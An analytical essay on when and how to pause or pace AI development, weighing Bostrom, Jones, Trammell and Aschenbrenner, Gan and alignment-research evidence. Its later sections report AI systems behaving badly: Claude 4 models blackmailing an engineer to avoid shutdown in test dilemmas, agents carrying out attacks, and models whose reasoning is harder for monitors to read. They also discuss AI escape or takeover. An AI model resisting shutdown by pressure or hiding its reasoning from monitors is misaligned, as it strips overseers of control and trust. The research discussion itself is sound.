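A heart patient chooses whether to have the operation, and nobody else dies if it fails. Häggström argues that launching superintelligence would need similar consent. He accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, so he asks for a solid majority of the world's population. He calls Bostrom's silence on consent a sign of a "shockingly elitist mindset."

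Kulveit had raised a similar point, that the calculation puts a social planner in charge of the patient's surgery. Bostrom answered that people can work out the trade-offs without deciding who should have the final say, just as a doctor can set out the odds for a patient. He also expects that the actual decision will probably not come from the most legitimate process. This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it leaves open what should happen if the calculation favours launching and most people say no. In that case, the calculation alone would not justify overruling them.

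Relying on averages causes a related problem. Bostrom notes that "risk" could also mean the share of humanity a launch would be expected to kill. A critic pointed out that, on that definition, the now-or-never model would favour killing 97% of people if the other 3% went on to live 1,400 years each. Bostrom replied that the simple model ignores fairness, and that deliberately killing some people may be worse than allowing a technology to advance, even when the expected deaths are equal. But if people have moral reasons beyond average life expectancy to reject that trade, they may also have such reasons to reject a gamble with everyone's life.

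### Whether the long lives would arrive

Bostrom says he picked 1,400 years somewhat arbitrarily, to illustrate how a launch could raise life expectancy even at high risk. The now-or-never result depends little on that figure. If a successful launch had only a 10% chance of bringing such long lives and otherwise changed nothing, the threshold would still be 77%. The timing results depend on it more. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the fall in risk needed to justify a one-year delay, starting from a 20% risk, would drop from 1.9 points to about 0.3, using Bostrom's death rate. People who doubt that AI will stop ageing therefore have less reason to hurry.

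The treatments might also reach only some people. If half the world got them, launching would still raise average life expectancy at any risk up to 94%. But the other half would face the same risk without living any longer, so for them any risk would be too high. If only 3,000 billionaires got the treatments, average life expectancy would rise by about four hours.

Several critics also object that the models include no outcome worse than immediate death. A small group in control of superintelligence could keep everyone else in permanent servitude, which many people would consider worse. Including such outcomes would make waiting more attractive if safety work could prevent them. Alignment research alone might not prevent them, since an AI that obeyed a tyrant would make them more likely.

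Others ask why people should risk building superintelligence when ordinary medicine might extend their lives. Bostrom agrees that such medicine would change the best date for launching superintelligence. If people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, waiting 50 years for superintelligence would carry no more risk of death than waiting less than ten years does now. Critics object that he never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is. He replies that longevity medicine has progressed slowly so far. He thinks AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, which he considers another reason for any pause to come as late as possible.

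## How growth, future generations and learning change the sum

Bostrom's 2026 models count only people alive now. Counting future people too, as the impersonal view does, can reverse a conclusion about whether to delay AI development. Valuing extra wealth differently, or having a chance to learn more before deciding, can also reverse it.

### Why extinction outweighs delay in "Astronomical Waste"

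Bostrom made the best-known argument from the impersonal view in a 2003 essay, "Astronomical Waste". He first argues that stars are burning energy that an advanced civilisation could use to support enormous numbers of worthwhile lives, so every year of delay in reaching that stage wastes a vast number of possible lives.

Bostrom concluded from this that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than speed, because extinction would lose far more than delay. Galaxies last for billions of years. If a good future would last a billion years, reaching it a year late loses about a billionth of it, while cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point gains a hundredth. That reduction in risk is therefore worth a delay of ten million years.

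Suppose a ten-year pause would halve a 2% risk of extinction. For people alive now, the pause would do more harm than good if AI would have prevented every death in the meantime, because it would lose about 680 million lives and save an expected 82 million. If everyone who might live in the next billion years counts equally, the expected good from the same pause is a million times the harm.

The argument assumes that creating happy people makes the world better, and that a life in a million years counts as much as one today. If people instead discount the future by 1% a year, a one-year delay lowers the value of everything that follows by about 1%, so cutting the risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of only about one year. At a 3% discount rate, it is worth about four months.

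Many philosophers reject discounting later lives just because they come later, but another reason to discount them is that humanity may die out from some other cause first. In his review of climate policy, the economist Nicholas Stern used a rate of 0.1% a year to account for this possibility. At that rate, one percentage point of risk is worth about ten years of delay. Bostrom's figure of ten million years therefore holds only if humanity, after surviving AI, is almost perfectly safe from everything else.

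### Barnett's objection

Barnett argues that the astronomical-waste argument applies better to an asteroid than to AI. An asteroid that killed everyone could end civilisation for good, whereas AIs that killed or disempowered humanity could go on to build their own civilisation with vast numbers of minds. A utilitarian who weighs all sentient beings equally has no reason in principle to prefer a human civilisation. On this view, an AI takeover might destroy little of the future's value, and the main loss would fall on people alive at the time. Those people also stand to gain from faster medical progress, which brings the question back to the person-affecting calculation.

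He concludes that the usual case for delay depends on a preference for the human species. He accepts that a utilitarian could defend delay in other ways, for example by showing that AIs would not be conscious or that a takeover would cause immense suffering. But he thinks people who favour delay rarely give evidence for such arguments.

In reply, one critic called it a strong claim that an AI civilisation would have comparable value, and said that Barnett can't shift the burden of proof by calling doubts about it speciesist. Barnett answered that the uncertainty is symmetric, since an AI civilisation could turn out better or worse than a human one. Another critic said that AIs would probably not care about the things people care about, so the universe would be worse by our standards. Barnett asked whose standards those were, since people disagree about values too, and suggested replacing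 "human values" with "North American values" to hear how arbitrary the argument sounds.

Let v be the expected value of an AI-run future as a share of the value of a human-run one. Cutting the risk of takeover by one percentage point is then worth (1 − v) × 10 million years of delay, which is still 100,000 years if v is 99%. Barnett therefore needs v to be almost exactly one, or higher, and the possibility that AIs might have lives worth living isn't enough to establish that.

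If an AI-run future is equally likely to be worth nothing or twice as much as a human one, its expected value relative to a human one, v, is one and the argument for delay disappears. If the better outcome is only as good as a human future, v is a half and the argument survives easily. The dispute therefore depends on whether an AI-run future could be much better than anything people would create. That is hard to show, because people who kept control could also create digital minds, after taking the time to learn which kinds would be happy.

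Some people also value the survival of human civilisation for its own sake. To test this, Barnett imagines two futures. In one, everyone alive gets 100 years in a utopia and then dies painlessly, and sentient aliens take over the Earth. In the other, everyone suffers for two years and dies in pain, and new humans replace them. He expects most people to choose the first. He is probably right, but they might still accept some delay in AI development to preserve the species.

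### How much risk economic growth is worth

Economists have asked a narrower question, which is how large a risk of extinction people should accept in order to become much richer. In an economics paper that a journal published the following year, Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, answers it with a standard formula for the well-being, or utility, that people get from consumption:

u(c) = ū + c^(1 − γ) / (1 − γ)

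Here c is consumption per person, and ū is a constant that makes being alive better than being dead. γ measures how fast extra consumption loses its value, whereas in Bostrom's formula it applied to years of life. When γ is 1, the formula becomes ū + log c and utility can rise without limit, but when γ is above 1, utility stays below ū however rich people become.

In the simpler of Jones's two models, AI makes consumption grow at rate g, and each year of using it carries a probability δ of ending the world. People should keep using it until:

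u(c) / (u′(c) × c) = g / δ

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. It is about six for the average American, since annual consumption is about $40,000 and policymakers' figures imply that a year of life is worth $250,000. It rises as people get richer. If AI brings 10% annual growth at a 1% annual risk, the right side is ten, so people should stop once a year of life is worth ten years of consumption.

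| γ | Years of using AI | Consumption multiplied by | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

The answers differ so much because the value of life rises slowly with consumption when γ is 1 and quickly when γ is higher. Raising the value of a year of life from six to ten takes a 55-fold increase in consumption when γ is 1, but only a 57% increase when γ is 2. If the yearly risk is 2%, the right side falls to five. A year of life is already worth more than that, so the average American should never start. Jones says he made up both risk figures to illustrate the trade-off.

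In Jones's model, poorer people should accept more risk. With γ at 2 and a yearly risk of 2%, someone who consumes half the American average would want to use AI for about five years, at a total risk of about 10%. The model therefore predicts that rich and poor people will disagree about how long to use AI, even if they agree about the danger.

### Why longer lives change the answer

Jones's other model treats the danger as a single gamble taken when people adopt AI. It also adds up the welfare of everyone alive at each date, including people not yet born, and discounts the future. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. With AI, consumption either grows by 10% a year or becomes infinite at once, and the death rate either stays the same or halves. The highest acceptable risks are:

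| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the deaths | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

Even infinite wealth justifies little risk when γ is 2. On Jones's figures, the average American's utility is six today and can never exceed seven, so infinite consumption would raise it by only a sixth. That gain alone would justify a risk of about 14%, but ordinary growth would eventually bring people close to the maximum anyway, which halves the figure to 7.1%.

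Living longer has no such ceiling, because it adds years at whatever level of well-being people have reached. With Jones's discount rate, halving the death rate, which doubles life expectancy, makes the future worth a third more. On this model, someone who expects AI to do this could reasonably accept a 25% chance of extinction for that benefit alone, if the only alternative is to do without AI. Someone who expects AI mainly to make people richer should be cautious.

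Giving future generations more weight can raise or lower the acceptable risk, depending on whether AI lengthens lives. If it doesn't, the acceptable risk falls, as the astronomical-waste argument would suggest. With infinite consumption and γ at 2, lowering the discount rate from 1% to −0.45% cuts the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%. (The rate can be negative because Jones subtracts the birth rate from it.) But if AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises to 91%.

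The 91% figure comes from population growth. The birth rate stays the same in the model, so a lower death rate makes the population grow half a percentage point faster forever, and with almost no discounting these extra people outweigh everything else. Jones argues that people would still accept a large risk without this growth, though the maximum falls to 50% in a simpler example where the number of births is constant and lives double in length.

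Jones also assumes that the gamble must be taken now or never. He notes that it may be best to delay AI while safety work lowers the risk, but he leaves this option out of his analysis. The omission matters a great deal when the future counts for so much. Under the assumptions that produce the 91% figure, a ten-year delay would lose only about 5% of the future's value, so it would be worthwhile if it cut a 50% risk to 47%.

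Jones also treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, since either gives each person a 10% chance of dying. He points out that many people feel extinction is worse, which would lower the acceptable risks.

### How much to pay for a lower risk

Two years later, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) moved from how much risk people should accept to how much they should spend to reduce it. American policymakers value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than a year's output per person. If the danger would arrive over the next two decades, spending 5% of GDP a year to prevent it could be justified, depending on how well the spending worked. Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP to deal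 with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

Jones finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on AI safety is justified in most of the cases he models, even when he gives no weight to future generations. This result depends on the spending being effective, and more money would achieve little if nobody knows how to make AI safer.

Forecasts collected by Karger and colleagues imply that a one-year delay might lower American output by about 1.5% in every later year. Over 20 years, this adds up to about 30% of one year's output. At the same $10 million a life, the delay would make up for that loss if it cut everyone's chance of dying in an AI catastrophe by about 0.3 percentage points. People would also die because new medicines arrived later, and those deaths could easily matter more than the lost output.

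Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, are much more cautious than Jones. In their model, a benevolent planner chooses between ordinary growth of 1.75% a year and an AI takeover that either raises growth to 30% or kills everyone at once. They assume that growth can explode only after a takeover, because human decisions would otherwise hold the economy back. With a discount rate of 3%, the planner should accept an extinction risk of at most 0.28% if γ is 1.5, and at most 45% if γ is 1.

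The 0.28% depends heavily on how the paper measures utility. It sets utility to zero at the minimum consumption needed to survive, and its results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. With γ at 1.5, a year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones's model. People are already so close to maximum utility that getting richer would add almost nothing. With Jones's value of life and everything else unchanged, the acceptable risk would be about 16%. The paper is therefore weak evidence that AI must be almost perfectly safe to be worth having.

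Their result for γ = 1 is less sensitive to this choice and still supports a substantial delay. The planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. At 30% growth, the economy would make up that loss in about seven years, so the sacrifice is smaller than it sounds. By the same reasoning, the planner should be willing to wait up to about eight years for growth to take off if waiting removed the risk. But the model leaves out longer lives, which Growiec and Prettner acknowledge would favour taking the risk.

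### Whether faster growth can lower total risk

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* that growth and safety often go together, because some dangerous technology already exists and further progress may help people escape the danger.

Their argument depends on the difference between state risk and step risk. State risk is danger that builds up the longer we stay at a level of capability, such as the yearly chance of a nuclear war. Step risk is the danger of moving to a higher level, such as the chance that a newly trained model turns out to be uncontrollable. Gan (2026) traces the distinction to a 2014 book by Bostrom and points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a model of pacing, that slowing down adds months of state risk but doesn't change step risk.

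In a 2024 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner start with state risk alone. If δ is the yearly risk of catastrophe, the chance of surviving forever is:

S = e^(−X), where X is the sum of δ over all future years

Suppose society would spend 50 years passing through a range of technology with a catastrophe risk of 0.1% a year. Those years would add 0.05 to the sum of yearly risks. If progress went twice as fast, society would spend 25 years there and add only 0.025. Faster progress might make the next few years more dangerous, but it would also bring forward the safer years that follow. If no safer years are coming, catastrophe is certain at any speed. Stopping forever also makes catastrophe certain eventually, because even a small constant yearly risk adds up without limit.

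They then explain that the danger might decline because, as people get richer, they value their lives more and miss the money less, so they spend a larger share of their income on safety. Risk first rises with technology and then falls, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. In the model, risk falls fast enough for humanity to have a chance of surviving forever only if γ is above 1, the same condition that makes people cautious in Jones's models.

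The benefit of speed is small in their worked example, though. The risk is 0.1% a year today and peaks about 25 years from now, and humanity has a 65% chance of surviving forever. A sudden ten-year leap in all technology would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points, and a ten-year stop would lower it by about the same amount. So if the stop also cut the risk from AI by more than about one percentage point, humanity would be safer overall.

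The result also applies to speeding up all technology together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that promoting vaccines while discouraging tools for making pathogens may do more for safety than changing the speed of all research. They also give an example in which protection improves with time and can't be sped up. Faster technological progress then gets ahead of protection, and can turn a possible catastrophe into a certain one. People who want to slow AI think safety research is like this, at least in part. If AI systems did most of the safety research, that research could speed up along with everything else.

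Step risk further weakens the case for speed. If each new technology carries a fixed chance of disaster, developing them sooner brings the risk forward without changing its size. If developing several at once is more dangerous than developing them one at a time, speed increases the total risk. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) quotes a passage from the 2025 text saying that the safest rate of growth is then finite, but still above zero as long as there is any state risk.

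2PM, a business newsletter, went too far in taking the paper as an argument against pausing AI and concluding that risk "is outrun". If the safest rate of progress is above zero, stopping all technology forever isn't the safest choice, but AI may already be progressing faster than that rate, in which case pacing it would lower the total risk. A commenter on *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to x risk and growth* also objected that even stagnation might be better if the risk is low now and the peak ahead is very high. At a risk of 0.1% a year, stagnation would last 1,000 years on average before disaster. For someone who discounts the future even slightly, that could be better than a large immediate risk.

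### Waiting to find out

In the models so far, people choose how to respond to a given risk. But people can also learn how dangerous a technology is, and this can make waiting worthwhile even when adopting it now would probably turn out well.

Suppose a technology would bring benefits of $10 billion a year for 20 years if it is safe, but has a 20% chance of being dangerous and doing $500 billion of permanent damage instead. Adopting it now has an expected value of $60 billion. If researchers would know by next year whether it was safe, waiting would have an expected value of $152 billion, because people would adopt it only if it was safe. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman (2024) study this kind of situation. In Jones's summary of their result, delaying a technology with large benefits and large costs can be best if the costs are somewhat irreversible. They also find that when the damage is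 large and grows with the technology's productivity, adoption should be slower if that productivity grows faster.

If people could undo the damage, waiting would lose its advantage. If a dangerous version did only $10 billion of harm before people noticed and switched it off, adopting it at once would be worth $158 billion, slightly more than waiting.

The economist Joshua Gans (2025) also challenges the assumption that people can learn about the harms without using the technology. If they learn only from use, they learn nothing by waiting a year. In the example with permanent damage, the wait would lower the expected value from $60 billion to $52 billion. Gans finds that learning from use generally favours faster adoption, especially when people can reverse it.

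People can learn from using a technology before everyone adopts it. If they used it at a tenth of full scale for a year, and any damage was also a tenth as large, the expected value would be $143 billion. Limited release to trusted users works in much the same way. The attacks by OpenAI's agents are an example of learning from use, because they revealed dangerous behaviour while the damage was still small.

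But a small trial helps only if it limits the damage. It can for fraud or bad medical advice, where the harm grows with the number of users. A system that could escape and take over would be nearly as dangerous with a thousand users as with a billion. If the trial could cause the full $500 billion of damage, it would be worth only $53 billion, less than adopting the technology outright. For such systems, people would have to learn from weaker models or from tests in secure conditions.

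Regulators may not know in advance how evidence about the dangers of AI will arrive. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) look for the rule that does best in the worst case, however people learn about the dangers. According to Gan, they find that this rule is an adaptive speed limit, which changes as evidence comes in. This supports pacing over a fixed pause, as long as regulators would actually relax the limit after good news and tighten it after bad news. But because the rule is chosen for the worst case, a regulator who was confident about how the evidence would arrive might do better on average with a different one.

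| Model | Verdict | Assumption that matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom (2003) | Accept very long delays for a small cut in extinction risk | Distant lives count fully, and humanity could last a billion years |
| Barnett | Future people give little reason for delay | An AI-run future would be about as valuable as a human one |
| Jones, wealth only | Accept a risk of 2–7% if γ is 2 or 3, and 35% or more if it is close to 1 | How fast extra consumption loses its value |
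| Jones, with longer lives | Accept a risk of about 25–30% if γ is 2 or 3 | AI halves the death rate, and the choice is now or never |
| Growiec and Prettner | Accept a risk of at most 0.28% if γ is 1.5 | People are already close to the highest possible well-being |
| Trammell and Aschenbrenner | Faster growth usually lowers total risk | Most danger is state risk, and safety keeps up with technology |
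| Acemoglu and Lensman | Adopt slowly | Some harm is permanent, and people learn about it over time |
| Gans | Adopt faster | People learn about harm mainly through use |
| Koh and Sanguanmoo | Set a speed limit that changes with the evidence | The regulator prepares for the worst way of learning |

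## Whether extra time makes AI safer

In most of the timing models above, waiting lowers the risk from AI at an assumed rate, and the best length of a delay depends heavily on that rate. The rate reflects safety productivity, or how much a given amount of safety research lowers catastrophe risk, and nobody has measured that productivity.

### What researchers would do with the time

Amodei writes that the question about slowing down was always "what would you do with the extra time?" He thinks there was no good answer in 2023, when alignment research was like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria, but that researchers can learn far more from current models. He also wants time for the public to debate how society should use AI, a benefit that doesn't depend on safety research.

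Amodei gives a good reason to think that safety work has become more productive since 2023, but he doesn't show how productive it is now. Lifland and the AI Futures Project think a year or two is far too short, even allowing for the companies' plans, which they call "nebulous", to have AI speed up safety research.

The two views are partly compatible. An extra year that halved a 20% risk would greatly reduce the danger, as Amodei hopes, but still leave a 10% chance of catastrophe. But Amodei also thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small", and the AI Futures Project thinks reducing them that far would take many years.

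### Four ways to pace a company

What researchers can do with extra time depends partly on how the government creates it. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, offer four options, which they worked out in about a week and call tentative:

- **A temporary pause.** Companies stop improving frontier models, including those they use only internally. One simple way to enforce this is to make them spend all their compute on serving customers.
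- **Minimum shares of compute.** Companies spend at least 70% of their compute on customers, for example, and 25% on safety research. They publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share, which discourages them from using it to make models more capable.
- **A lag on AI used in AI research.** Companies may use a model for this work only if it finished training at least nine months earlier, for example. Amodei's 60-to-90-day wait is a shorter version of the same idea.
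- **A risk ceiling.** Each company must keep its catastrophe risk below a limit, such as 1% a month, as judged by outside assessors.

The group would start with the pause, then use either the compute shares or the lag while working towards the ceiling. It considers the ceiling ideal because a company with strong evidence of safety could move faster. But a ceiling of 1% risk of catastrophe a month is not very strict. If three companies each ran that risk every month, the chance of a catastrophe within a year would be about 30%.

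A ceiling also requires someone to measure the risk. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, a post on the same group's blog, Westover (2026) argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a dangerously capable model is safe. Assessors would have to rely on unprincipled judgements, and companies under pressure to continue would probably get approval anyway. Westover compares the approach to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge.

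### Gan's model of a ceiling and a deadline

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks when a government could promise to limit both the danger from AI and the delay. His model starts when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it outperforms top experts at nearly all mental work. At full speed, in his main scenario, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% risk that people permanently lose control of AI. The model works as follows:

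1. A company divides its compute among customers, capability research and safety research. At full speed, the shares are 45%, 50% and 5%. Total compute doubles every six months.
2. Safety research builds a stock of knowledge, S, which makes every later model less dangerous.
3. Danger comes both from running the current model and from moving to a stronger one, the state risk and step risk described earlier. At any moment, the monthly hazard is (state hazard + step hazard × speed of progress) × e^(−S). Adding 0.69 to S halves it.
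4. Adding up the hazard over the whole period gives a total, H. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).
5. The government sets a ceiling on the monthly hazard. In the scenario this is about 1.6% for each of three companies, or 4.9% in all.
6. The government also sets a deadline. A foreign rival would need about a year to catch up, so no level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late.

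Without any safety knowledge, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so researchers would have to halve the danger 5.8 times. In Gan's main scenario, one halving takes 2.9 months if all compute goes to safety, so the work takes at least 17.2 months. The deadline allows 30 months, the original 18 plus 12 of delay. But if safety research were less than 57% as productive as he assumes, no rule could meet both the ceiling and the deadline.

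To keep both, Gan proposes a plan he calls learn-then-replay. For the first 12 months, the company stops capability research and puts all its compute into safety. Its compute quadruples during that year, so it can then follow the original 18-month path using an eighth of its compute for capability research instead of half, with the rest going to safety. The company reaches every level of capability exactly a year later than it would have under the original plan.

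This plan keeps both promises if safety research is at least 69% as productive as Gan assumes. At exactly 69%, the plan leaves a catastrophe risk of 8%, while going at full speed would carry a risk of about 88% by the same equations. If research is as productive as Gan assumes, the risk is 2% under the plan and 75% at full speed.

### What customers give up

Under learn-then-replay, customers lose 13% of the value of the AI services they would otherwise receive over five years. The loss is fairly low because AI improves and compute grows, so most of the five-year value comes near the end. Customers lose all of the value in the first two years because the company serves nobody until month 30. That is much harsher than an ordinary pause, which leaves existing models on sale. If the full-speed period lasted 36 months instead of 18, the five-year loss would be 43%.

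Better evidence would reduce the loss. If the government could be sure that safety research was at least as productive as Gan assumes, 7.5 months of learning would be enough, and the company could keep serving customers during the replay. Customers would lose 4.1% of the five-year value, but still about half of the two-year value. This plan leaves a risk of 8% rather than 2%, because it includes only enough research to meet the ceiling.

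Gan's cost figures leave out deaths from delayed medicine. If AI would eventually prevent 10% of deaths, a one-year delay for patients would cause about 6 million more deaths. Cutting the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 8% would save an expected 5.5 billion lives if the catastrophe killed everyone. If the risk at full speed were only 10%, the plan would cut it to about 0.6% by Gan's equations, saving an expected 770 million lives, still far more than the delay would lose. The comparison depends much more on whether safety research works than on whether the starting risk is 75%.

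### How the use of a pause changes its value

The same pause can lower the risk a lot or a little, depending on how the company uses its compute. The following figures come from applying Gan's equations to a 12-month pause at the start of the period, after which the company repeats its original path. Each column assumes a 75% risk without the pause.

| Use of compute during the pause | Risk if research is as productive as Gan assumes | Half as productive | A tenth as productive | No effect |
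|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of it serves customers | 57% | 67% | 74% | 76% |
| Safety research keeps its usual 5% | 40% | 57% | 72% | 76% |
| Capability research's share moves to safety | 15% | 38% | 68% | 76% |

The risk falls even when all compute serves customers, because Gan assumes that companies learn something about safety just from studying the models they already run. More compute speeds up safety research, but with diminishing returns, so 20 times the usual compute makes it only 2.7 times as fast.

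If safety research has no effect, a pause slightly raises the risk, because people are exposed to the current model for another year. Slower development can raise it more. Gan finds that if safety research is useless, minimum compute shares that delay AI by a year would raise the risk from 75% to about 80%. A 21-month lag on the models used for AI research would raise it to about 92%, because companies would run the most dangerous models for longer.

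### When an extra month is worth most

Gan gives a simple test of whether another month of waiting lowers the risk:

value of a month = m × A − w

The value of a one-month pause is mA − w, where m is the rate at which a month of research reduces later danger, A is the total hazard still ahead, and w is the hazard from running the current model for that month. At the start of the period, with the usual 5% of compute going to safety, this is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117. A pause then would lower the overall risk from 75% to about 72%.

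In Gan's main scenario, the earliest months of a pause are the most valuable, and the value of another month turns negative at month 15.9. By then the current model is so dangerous that running it for another month adds more risk than the research removes. A pause remains useful until month 16.7 if the company moves its capability compute to safety, but only until month 14.8 if it sends everything to customers.

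This seems to conflict with Bostrom's advice to reach AGI quickly and then pause, which assumes that safety research goes fastest once people can study the real system. Gan tests that idea by letting research become three times as productive over the period. Even then, a 12-month pause works best at the start, because the knowledge gained protects people from then on. Waiting helps noticeably only if, in addition, half of what researchers learn from early models stops being useful for later ones. The best time to start is then month 9.2, and the pause leaves a risk of 27% instead of 30%.

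In these cases, little is therefore lost by starting a pause early, but a pause that starts too late can be harmful. Gan's timeline begins only when AI fully automates software engineering, however, so his result does not support a pause in 2023. The result also depends on how the danger is spread over time, and in his scenario three-quarters of it comes in the last three months.

### Judgements in place of measurements

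Gan's inputs are estimates based on judgement. The 75% risk, the 18-month period and the year of lead all come from the AI Futures Project. Others put the danger much lower. Gan cites one group of forecasters who gave a 25% chance of an AI takeover by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5% to 10%.

Gan's figure for safety productivity is also indirect. It comes from the AI Futures Project's guess that a good system of risk assessment would lower the risk from 75% to 40%. Gan treats that system as a 12-month pause and calculates how productive safety research would have to be to achieve the same reduction. At the usual 5% of compute, a month of research would have to remove 8.3% of all later danger. The model starts from a guess that extra time makes AI safer, so it can't be evidence for that claim.

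The guess is optimistic by some standards. A reduction of 8.3% a month compounds to about 64% in a year. Bostrom's usual example was 10% a year, and he allowed a rate as high as 70% only for the first 3.6 months after AGI. The guess is also hard to reconcile with the AI Futures Project's view that safety needs many years, although the group might not regard even an 8% risk as acceptable.

A short delay could still be worthwhile if research were much less productive than Gan assumes. For people alive today, a one-year delay broke even if it cut the risk by about 0.5 percentage points from a starting level of 20%. Research a tenth as productive as Gan assumes would cut that risk by about two percentage points in a year, before subtracting the danger of running existing models in the meantime. Promising both a strict ceiling on risk and a short deadline requires high productivity, but to justify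 a modest delay, it may be enough to know that productivity isn't close to zero.

### What alignment research has achieved

In 2025 Anthropic found that its Claude 4 models sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports how the company reduced this behaviour, using experiments on older models.

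Researchers first trained a model on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptations similar to those in their test, but its rate of bad behaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also gave ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much data it fell to about 1%. The researchers then trained the model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas instead, and achieved the same improvement with one twenty-eighth of the data.

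The advice training also carried over better to other situations. Training on cases like the test improved the test score but didn't reduce bad behaviour in separate audits. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on test-like cases is risky because it makes problems harder to detect without doing much to remove them. A company that spent its extra time this way could report excellent results even though its AI was hardly any safer.

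Related work by Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) suggests why such effects are hard to predict. They trained models on documents about how an AI should behave before giving them the usual alignment training. Two models with identical alignment training could end up with different values, depending on the documents used earlier.

In December, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) gave a less encouraging picture of alignment training at Anthropic. Lindsey's team, which studies the internal workings of models, found that such training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the results on ethical advice, because researchers have found some training that carries over to new situations, even though much of the training they use does not.

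Lindsey also describes how researchers often look for bad intentions in a model's written reasoning, a method that may become less useful as models improve. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. If this trend continues, some of what researchers learned from older models will no longer help keep newer ones safe. In Gan's model, that kind of loss makes an early pause less valuable.

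All this progress came while companies were developing AI at full speed, so it doesn't show what researchers would achieve in a pause. Most of it also concerns models that can't yet take over. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, called most current models "pretty well aligned" but was still very worried about future ones.

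### Whether AI speeds up safety research too

AI can now do some of the research on both safety and capability. If it speeds up both equally, researchers can still do as much safety work before each new level of capability as they could without AI's help, and each extra month of delay allows more safety work than it used to. If it speeds up capability research more, they can do less safety work before each new level.

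Suppose AI makes capability research twice as fast and safety research 20% faster. A capability gain that once took 12 months would take six, and in those six months researchers would do only as much safety work as they once did in 7.2 months. To leave time for the full 12 months' worth, companies would have to delay the capability gain by four months. It would still arrive two months earlier than it would have without AI's help.

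On the capability side, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance explains about 80% of the current speed-up. The estimated pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old one, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and is 1.4 times when METR includes models from other companies. Outsiders can't fully check these figures because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

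*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested automated researchers built with Claude Opus 4.8 on ten alignment problems, including deception and flattery. The automated researchers read the literature, proposed training methods and tried them out. Their best methods beat those of 28 experienced people who had up to eight hours each. These methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Giving the automated researchers human ideas to start from didn't improve their results.

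Eight hours is a short time for a research project, and benchmarks for these problems already existed. The result shows that AI can do useful safety research when the work is easy to score. Chen and colleagues say it is hard to measure whether automation speeds up alignment research as a whole.

Many of the most important safety questions are difficult to score. frmsaul (2026), in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, gives the example of whether a technique will keep working on smarter models. People still have to decide which measurements matter, although AI could free up their time by doing the easily scored work. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) similarly argues that safety may be harder to accelerate than capability because it is harder to measure. frmsaul adds that companies are concentrating on automating capability research, and wants more benchmarks for safety research so that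 AI improves at both. For now, AI probably speeds up capability research more than safety research, but no one seems to have compared the two directly.

### What measurement would settle the question

The best test would hold the AI model constant and vary the safety research. Each time a company trained a new model, it would align one copy with its current methods and another with its methods from six months earlier. Outside evaluators would then run the same audits on both copies and keep the audits secret, so that nobody could train a model to pass them.

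If the older methods left serious misbehaviour in 4% of audits and the newer ones in 2%, six months of research would have halved the rate. The evaluators would then apply both sets of methods to the next, more capable model. If the newer methods still halved the rate, the benefit of the research would have carried over. If the rates on that model were 4% and 3.8%, most of the benefit would have disappeared.

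The evaluators would also need to know how much research produced the improvement. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes the same kind of audited compute reports as Larsen and Dean, with safety research counted separately. Together with the audits, the reports would show how much safety a given amount of compute had produced, though they would not show on their own whether the research worked. Repeating the test as AI took over more of the research would also show whether safety was keeping up with capability.

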